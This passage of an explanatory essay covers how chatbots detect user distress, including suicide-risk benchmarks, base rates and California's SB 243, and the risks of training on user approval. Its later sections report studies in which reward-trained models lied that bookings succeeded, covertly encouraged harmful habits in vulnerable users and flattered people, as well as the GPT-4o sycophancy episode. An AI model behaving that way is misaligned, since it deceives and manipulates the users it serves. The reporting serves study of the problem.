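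In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate conversations between chatbots and simulated users with assigned levels of suicide risk. Their ratings had a reliability of about 0.77, which barely changed when GPT-4o was added as another rater. Agreement may have been easier because some criteria concerned specific acts, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk. On that criterion, GPT-4o gave the worst grade, "High Potential for Harm", in half of its 90 ratings because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

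Asking the user directly would often be the most useful thing a chatbot could do, because people in very different states can write the same words. A novelist and a person planning suicide may both request a farewell letter from a character who has lost everything. If the two conversations are identical, a system that has only the text cannot distinguish them. A direct question at least gives the two people a chance to answer differently.

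### Users whose distress is invented

Several newer evaluations use simulated users, which avoids the problem of finding out how a real person feels. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that it might be about the user's own death.

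The evaluator decides in advance whether a simulated user is suicidal, so the right answer is known, but real people in that state may not write the same things. Transluce used anonymised data about real conversations with ChatGPT and Claude to make its simulated users more realistic. *K-Bench* (2026) went further and compared its synthetic patients directly with real conversations between people and AI. It lets risk emerge over as many as 20 turns, and found that current models can perform very well under those conditions.

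Recognising a crisis does not guarantee a good response. *DistressBench* (2026) tests 25 leading models on suicide and self-harm, using 718 conversations written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the cases where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one required action, such as naming the right crisis service.

Most of these tests concern emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, developed with the help of more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. This wider range is closer to the ordinary meaning of "distress", but it will probably be harder to define, since there is no clear point at which a bad week at work should change a chatbot's behaviour.

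### Signs spread over several conversations

Suppose someone writes on Monday that there is no point in going on, and on Thursday asks for help with a letter about who should take the dog. Thursday's conversation alone gives little sign of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries" for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time.

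In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. When the signs were spread over several conversations, the rate rose by 39% on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

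The lower score matters because a note can still be used after the conversation it came from has ended. If a summary wrongly records that the novelist was describing her own plans, every later conversation that uses it will start from the same mistake. Reading more conversations then adds less evidence than it seems to, much as asking a man with slurred speech three times doesn't help a robot that misrecognises what he says.

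### How often a warning is right

Three numbers describe a detector's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is the number someone needs when they receive a warning.

Predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

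$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

Suppose that 0.15% of a million weekly users are planning suicide, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. These accuracy figures are illustrative, since OpenAI's article gives none for its own system.

| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
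|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 12% of the flagged users (1,350 of 11,335) are true cases. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the people who are not at risk, but there are 666 of them for every person at risk.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the company does when a conversation is flagged. If the chatbot displays the number of a crisis line, about seven people see it unnecessarily for each person who may need it, and most of them can ignore it. If the company alerts a teenager's parents, about seven families are frightened by mistake for each family that is correctly alerted. Missing someone in distress can be worse. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that such safeguards did not send alerts they should have. A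 company can miss fewer cases by lowering the threshold for an alert, but it will then alarm more families by mistake.

A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Running another detector with the same accuracy on the 11,335 flagged users would leave 1,215 true cases and about 100 false ones, for a predictive value of 92%. Sensitivity would drop from 90% to 81%. But two programs that read the same conversation will often misclassify the same short story, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

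### Where a figure of 0.15% could come from

The arithmetic also affects the prevalence estimates. The share of users whom a detector flags is

$$\text{flagged} = \text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi).$$

If nobody at all were planning suicide, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.15% would still flag 0.15% of users. A company that published the flagged share as its prevalence estimate would report the same figure as OpenAI, and every case would be an error. Smaller error rates also matter. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a flagged share of 0.15% is compatible with these base rates:

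| False-positive rate | True base rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% |
| 0.05% | 0.11% |
| 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 0.15% | 0% |

This does not mean that OpenAI's cases are imaginary. Some people who use ChatGPT are certainly suicidal, and the company may review flagged conversations or correct for errors before it publishes an estimate. The illustrative detector with 99% specificity would have flagged 1.1% of users, not 0.15%, so OpenAI's method must be much more specific or include some further step. But the true rate could still be well above or well below 0.15%, and outsiders can't tell which without the error rates. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on its numbers, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

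A detector that reads every message has to be even more accurate because each message is another chance for a false positive, just as each check is for a robot that checks for assent every second. If someone sends 50 messages a week and errors are independent, keeping the weekly false-positive rate at 0.15% requires a rate of about 3 in 100,000 per message.

### Comparing a detector with clinicians

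*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the kind of figures missing from OpenAI's account. It examines 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Their most informative test used 600 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians who had not seen the automated judge's classifications found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge was a language model that read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings agreed. It flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% and its positive predictive value was 55% (6 of 11). At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 15%.

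The perfect sensitivity is based on only six cases, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 54%. Random sampling is a slow way to find more cases when the state is rare. At a base rate of 0.15%, a sample of 600 conversations would contain about one true case, and clinicians would have to read around 67,000 to find a hundred.

Sampling only flagged conversations takes much less work, but it cannot show how many cases the detector missed. Suppose the company with a million users also checks 5,000 of its unflagged users and finds no one at risk. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate among unflagged users could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. That would mean 593 missed cases among all 988,665 of them, so the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 69%. Stamatis and colleagues sensibly also checked, with clinicians' help, 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one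 or two of its four readings, where missed cases seem most likely. They found none in which Ash had failed to respond to a crisis.

Ash also has a separate safety classifier. In the 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that this classifier had missed. Ash itself had given crisis information in 77 of them. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

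Clinicians reviewing the flagged conversations agreed 97% of the time about whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues found far less agreement about the quality of responses, but the clinicians' question was easier because it concerned what a conversation contained. The clinicians could not tell what users were thinking but did not write.

### California's requirement to measure suicidal thoughts

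The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish the protocol's details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

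This duty depends on what a user *expresses*, which a program can look for in the text. Another clause goes further and requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is a state of mind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation", so developers must decide for themselves which signs count and which methods qualify.

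An operator could reasonably claim to comply by giving users an established questionnaire, by testing a classifier against clinicians' judgments, or by building a classifier on signs that published research has linked to suicidal thoughts. A classifier of the last kind can be too inaccurate for screening if, for example, it relies on frequent use of "I" and of absolute words such as "always", which research has linked to depression.

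From July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and nothing else. The office publishes data from the reports.

With this information, the office can check that an operator has a protocol, has published details, and has reported a number. Anyone can also open an account, type a message expressing suicidal thoughts, and see whether a referral appears. To verify the reported number, the office would need the operator's logs, which the law does not give it the power to inspect. An earlier draft required third-party audits, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

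The number of referrals is very weak evidence of whether the measurement works. Two operators could each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are suicidal. One might refer 1,350 of the suicidal users and 650 other people, while the other refers 300 of the suicidal users and 1,700 other people. If each person gets one referral, both operators report 2,000. A rise from one year to the next could mean that more users were suicidal, that the service had grown, or that the operator had lowered its threshold. Under the law, operators also count referrals rather than people, so one user who sees the notice 40 times adds 40 to the total.

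A regulator could learn much more if operators reported sensitivity and predictive value, estimated on a random sample of their own users against a named criterion. The current report has no place for them. Operators might have to disclose these figures in court instead, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A judge may then have to decide what "evidence-based" means.

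Better measurement would also raise privacy problems. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that operators may have to analyse and keep intimate conversations to detect risk, which could conflict with privacy law and what users want. Studies that ask users how they feel and link the answers to their conversations would create even more sensitive records.

### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure depression by asking people about their symptoms. The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, asks how often nine symptoms have bothered a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. The ninth question is about suicidal thoughts, and a shorter version, the PHQ-8, leaves it out.

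*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compares people's scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, with what they write to a chatbot. 766 people donated their ChatGPT histories and completed the questionnaire, and 195 of them scored 10 or more. A larger share of this group's conversations were about mental health (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others), and a larger share took place between 11 pm and 5 am (14.2%, compared with 9.7%). But in conversations about health, ChatGPT suggested professional help to both groups at nearly the same rate.

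The researchers then tried to predict from language alone who had scored 10 or more. Their best model, which used the frequency of different word categories, identified 48.7% of the participants who had scored that high, and 34.1% of the people it flagged were correct matches. This means about 95 flags were correct and 184 were false. Picking the same number of people at random would have produced about 71 correct flags. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the method is too weak for screening.

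This result shows that general habits of language can be a poor match for people's own reports, even with a base rate of 25%. It doesn't prove that conversations contain too little information. A modern language model that follows the meaning of a conversation might do better than a count of word categories. The questionnaire also covered only the past two weeks, while the histories went back much further, and someone who was depressed last year may be well today.

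Two studies of Ash suggest how much people leave out of a conversation. *Beyond Simulations* found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of randomly chosen conversations. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), 60.6% of PHQ-9 responses from people who talked to Ash indicated at least some suicidal thoughts. These figures are compatible because the first covers single conversations and the second covers two weeks of a person's life, and users who complete a questionnaire may differ from those who don't. But a program that interpreted every conversation perfectly could still miss many people who would disclose suicidal thoughts if someone asked.

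With a base rate of 60.6%, the illustrative detector's flags would be correct 99% of the time, instead of 12%. An operator that validated its detector on people seeking help and then applied it to everyone would greatly overstate how often its flags were correct.

Questionnaires also have faults. People can hide suicidal thoughts, especially if they expect their parents or the police to see the answer. Jafari and colleagues note that clinicians rarely treat a PHQ-9 score as definitive by itself. A chatbot's replies may also change how the user feels, so a questionnaire completed after a conversation may not describe how the user felt at the start.

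### Faces and smartwatches

Cameras and watches can collect evidence of distress without interrupting anyone, which makes them attractive for systems such as care robots whose rules make an exception for distress. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces. They concluded that people scowl when angry and frown when sad more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The same facial movement can also accompany different emotions. People also scowl when concentrating, so software that detects scowls very accurately may still be a poor guide to anger.

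Smartwatch stress scores are a less direct measure of what a person feels. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* explains how one popular Garmin model produces them. An optical sensor on the wrist measures small variations in the time between heartbeats. Every three minutes, an algorithm uses these variations to estimate where the body is between rest and arousal, and converts this to a "stress" score from 0 to 100. The watch gives no score during exercise, but posture and the time of day may still affect the score.

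Excitement also arouses the body. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, describes a study by van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's stress score was associated with moderately and highly intense positive moods. It was not associated with negative moods of high arousal, which are much closer to what most people mean by stress. In another study in the review, by Rosenbach and colleagues, the score barely helped predict how stressed people said they were, and plain heart rate did better.

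Laboratory results look much better. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* includes a study in which 30 students wore sensors while solving Sudoku puzzles in noisy, monitored and comforting surroundings. The best programs classified their stress with 95% to 99% accuracy. But each student gave only three stress ratings, one for each setting. If most students found the same setting stressful, a program could score well by recognising the setting from its effects on the body, such as the way people breathe or move in a noisy room. Such a program would be little use for detecting distress in someone using a chatbot at home at night.

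### When the signals disagree

Suppose that a user's messages sound desperate, but her watch shows a calm heart rate and she reports no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. The Sudoku study would treat the questionnaire as correct, because its programs learned to predict self-reports. Stamatis and colleagues would rely on clinicians who read the messages. Each detector's published accuracy depends on which criterion is used, and a program could score 95% against one and do little better than chance against the other.

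These criteria are all proxies for distress. Jafari and colleagues point out that psychiatry has no biological test that could settle such disagreements, and that clinicians rely on self-reports, observed behaviour and expert consensus. Later events are also a poor criterion. Suicide attempts are rare, many people with suicidal thoughts never make one, and a successful intervention would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

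The best criterion depends on what the rule is for. If a chatbot should stop a conversation that a user finds upsetting, her own report is the best criterion, because the rule is about how the conversation feels to her. If it should detect suicidal thoughts, a reasonable criterion is a private interview soon afterwards by a trained clinician who does not know whether the chatbot flagged her. The clinician can ask what she meant, notice hesitation, and follow up on answers that don't fit her messages. Heart rate might be the right criterion for a rule about physical arousal, but few people want a chatbot to follow such a rule.

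The interviewer may also be wrong, and some users will refuse to take part, perhaps including those in the most danger. Disagreements between the measures can help a company find out which one is wrong. If users whom the program flags often deny suicidal thoughts in the interview but report them a week later, the interview is probably missing cases. If they keep denying such thoughts and turn out to have been writing fiction, the program flagged them wrongly.

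A chatbot has to respond before such a study could be done. It can ask the user directly about distress and offer a crisis line on fairly weak evidence, since neither does much harm if the user is fine. Contacting a parent or the emergency services without the user's agreement needs stronger evidence.

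## Training an AI on signs of user approval

Developers use signs of a user's state of mind to train chatbots as well as to detect states such as distress. For training, the usual sign is approval, such as a thumbs-up. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the aim is to satisfy users, the thumbs-up is a proxy for the latent state of satisfaction.

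A chatbot can earn more thumbs-ups by giving better responses, or by falsely claiming that a task succeeded when the user can't check. It can also change its users so that they come to approve of things they would once have rejected.

A validation study before training can easily miss this. Suppose a company compares thumbs-ups with careful interviews for 10,000 responses. Only 100 of the responses are flattering but useless, and 90 of those get a thumbs-up. For the other 9,900, the rating conflicts with the interview 3% of the time. The measurement gap is about 4%. If training raises the share of flattering, useless responses from 1% to 40%, the gap rises to about 38%, even though users react to each kind of response as they did before.

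### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot at Meta on signs of user approval. Users can react to the chatbot's messages with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart, then checked it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained directly to earn hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

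They then used the predictor as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, hearts rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the predictor and by 28% with a larger one. The predictor was therefore still a useful guide to hearts, but the test did not show whether hearts were still a good guide to satisfaction. The evidence linking hearts to satisfaction came from ordinary use, where people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week.

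Users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, so when the reward for hearts was too strong, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both versions. The paper's introduction describes a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28% came from the version whose helpfulness fell most.

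### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much worse this could get. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from other language models playing the users. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four settings:

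| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

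The simulated users rated responses from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the profiles did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

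This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are gameable and a model harms all of them and nobody else, it behaves well in 98% of conversations, and someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The model trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from the original on standard tests of toxicity or of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

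Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

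No real users took part, and some of the settings are artificial. For example, the booking tool always fails, and simulated users who follow harmful advice have a good experience. The experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but we can't use them to estimate how often it would.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

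The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much this reward contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure, among other things, how often users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not it has improved, so the result was weaker evidence than it would have been for earlier models. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions. In its first statement, reproduced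 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics are good.

### What researchers measured in 2026

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand value judgments or personal decisions over to the AI. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

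We would expect this pattern if approval were a poor guide to people's interests, but it is only a correlation. The risky conversations were more often about relationships and health, and people may give more thumbs-ups on those topics anyway. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may really want to defer to an AI.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets of people's choices between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user's claim was valid. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points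 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they like better, but favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Whether approval rewards misplaced agreement therefore seems to depend a lot on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three openly documented models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language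 Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before preference training.

These results make it doubtful that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in general. They are less informative about the GPT-4o update, because Yang and colleagues studied fixed collections of preferred and rejected responses, whereas OpenAI had added feedback from its own users. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that people's judgments matter at every stage of training, including earlier ones such as the choice of data.

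### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of data on what users do is enough by itself to solve the problem. The paper describes a person by a goal $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$.

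For any planner $p$, they define an opposite planner $-p$, which treats each goal as $p$ would treat its negative. If $p$ always chooses the best action, $-p$ always chooses the worst. Giving the opposite planner the opposite goal produces the original behaviour:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R).$$

Take two users who can choose between a flattering answer and a blunt one:

| User | Value of flattering answer | Value of blunt answer | Way of choosing | Choice |
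|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Picks the highest value | Flattering |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 | +1 | Picks the lowest value | Flattering |

The two users want opposite things but act identically in every situation, so watching them for longer doesn't help tell them apart. Asking them doesn't help either, because answering is also an action, and the perverse user would give the wrong answer. The same behaviour also fits a third user, who wants nothing and acts out of habit.

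Perfectly perverse people don't exist, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't rule out the perverse explanation either. Reversing both the planner and the goal adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the rational one. They also argue that a realistic account, with a sensible goal and a long list of human biases, is more complicated than some absurd alternatives.

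Real people can be hard to interpret even when they aren't perverse. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and one unlikely pair of cards would beat her. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we make assumptions about how her choices reflect her goals.

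People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*. They concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't be inferred from observation alone.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows how added assumptions can let a developer infer what someone values. People who rate an AI react to what they think it did. In an experiment the paper cites, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball can conclude that they value grasping, and reward the AI for that instead.

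In the mathematical version, each thing the AI does has a list of features. Let $\lambda$ be the true features, $\epsilon$ the features the evaluator believes are present, and $r$ the value she places on each. Then

$$\text{rating} = \epsilon \cdot r, \qquad \text{true value} = \lambda \cdot r.$$

The developer knows the features, the beliefs and the ratings, and has to work out $r$.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates a piece of valid code without noticing that it has a security hole. If she never notices a hole in any of the code she rates, her ratings don't show how much she minds holes, or even whether she dislikes them. The problem disappears if she also rates valid code with a hole she does notice. Suppose she gives the first piece a 9 and the second a 2. A hole must then be worth −7 to her, so the true value of the first piece to her is 2, even though she rated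 it 9.

In general, the ambiguity disappears if every change to $r$ that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves all the true values the same. Lang and Forré call this *completeness*. It is guaranteed if the true features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of the features the evaluator believed she saw:

$$\lambda(\text{behaviour}) = \sum_i z_i\, \epsilon(\text{rated example}_i).$$

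The weights $z_i$ can be negative and can differ from one behaviour to another.

This answers Armstrong and Mindermann by assuming part of what observation can't establish. Under the formula for ratings, the evaluator gives higher ratings to what she believes is better, which rules out a perverse evaluator by assumption. The developer must also know what she believes. Lang and Forré accept that exact knowledge is unrealistic, but prove that a broader model of her beliefs can be enough if it is complete and can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building this broader model from large AI models.

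Beliefs are also latent states, so errors in the belief model would create another measurement gap. But it may be easier to find out whether an evaluator noticed a security hole than what she ultimately wants.

### Before or after

Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator's values stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when an AI can change them. In its first example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and is truly satisfied. A thumbs-up from her would correctly record that satisfaction, but the Alice who first asked for help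 might be horrified.

Their model lets the person's way of evaluating actions depend on a mental state, which the AI's actions can alter. In another example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but a system can turn him into a believer by showing him some. Bob values being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, the total depends on which Bob does the evaluating:

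| Whose evaluation counts | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is each time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If showing Bob nothing is worth 0, it is the best option only under the first way of counting. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time in effect score each moment by the user's evaluation at that moment. They compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback to using the person's final evaluation, because people judge a response after it may have influenced them.

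The person as they were before the influence is not always the right judge either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, so an assistant that served his original ambition would make him miserable. They also point out that the numbers in Bob's example can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics can't determine whose evaluation should count. The criterion "satisfies the user" is therefore incomplete unless the specification defines whether "the user" is the person before or after the system has influenced them.

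Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide this and find problems with all of them. One of the most cautious allows a system to influence a person only if every version of the person that could result would prefer that influence to having no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. That would be a problem for a therapy chatbot or tutor, which is useful largely because it changes people.

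### Measures kept out of training

A developer can keep some measures of satisfaction out of training and use them only to check the result, but they also have to stay out of the choice between versions. Suppose a company makes 20 equally good versions of a chatbot and measures each with a random error of about one point. The highest scorer will appear almost two points better than the average by luck. The company can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on new users. Han and colleagues recommend using their predictor of hearts, together with other checks, to decide which versions to release. This would select for high scores on the predictor even among versions that never trained on it.

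The measure also has to cover the relevant harm and people. The sycophancy tests in Williams and colleagues' study were not part of the training, but they often showed no change even when every simulated user was gameable. In the therapy setting, they showed no change when only 2% of users were gameable. A better test would use conversations like those in training and report results for vulnerable users separately.

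### Asking again later

Some bad responses look good only for a short time. A user who is falsely told that her flight is booked may be pleased until she reaches the airport, so asking her for a rating after that would expose the lie. *RLHS* (2025) trains models on feedback given after a simulation of what would happen next. Models trained on immediate feedback got higher ratings at first, but models trained on hindsight feedback got higher ratings later and served users better.

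Delaying the user's evaluation helps when the facts emerge over time, but it can make matters worse if the system has changed the user in the meantime. Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories in any interview after he came to believe them. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) describes a similar problem for systems that infer mental states. If a system classifies someone as anxious and adjusts its questions and advice, the person may later report more anxiety. The system may have been right, or it may have made the person more anxious, or taught them to describe the same feelings differently. A new questionnaire can't show which of these happened if the person has spent weeks interpreting their feelings with the system's help.

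### Comparing users with non-users

Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how the person's values would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe this difference in a single person, but a randomised trial can estimate it for a group. A company could take 2,000 people who want to use its chatbot and give a random half access now and the rest access in three months. At the end of the wait, interviewers who don't know who had access would ask both groups about their values. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot probably caused the difference.

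A trial of this size could still miss targeted harm. Suppose that 5% of people develop some harmful habit without the chatbot, and that the chatbot causes it in every member of a vulnerable 2%. The rate among users would rise to 6.9%, and a trial with 1,000 people in each group would miss this difference more than half the time. If the company recruited 100 vulnerable people for each group and analysed them separately, the effect would be obvious. But the company would have to know in advance who was vulnerable, while the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to identify vulnerable users during training.

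Even a clear difference would show only that the chatbot had changed people, which a good tutor would also do. The company could therefore ask everyone at the start which changes they would welcome, and count a change as a success only if the person endorses it both before and after. This would include a smoker who wants to quit and does, but not Bob's conversion. The rule is less strict than requiring approval from every possible version of a person, but it would still reject some good changes. For example, a student might start a course certain that poetry is a waste of time and finish it reading poems for pleasure.

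## Whether a proof of safety can refer to people's minds

A randomised trial can reveal that a chatbot changed its users only after it has changed them. Some researchers would rather have a proof of safety before an AI system acts at all. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what such a proof would need:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world;
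- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of that model;
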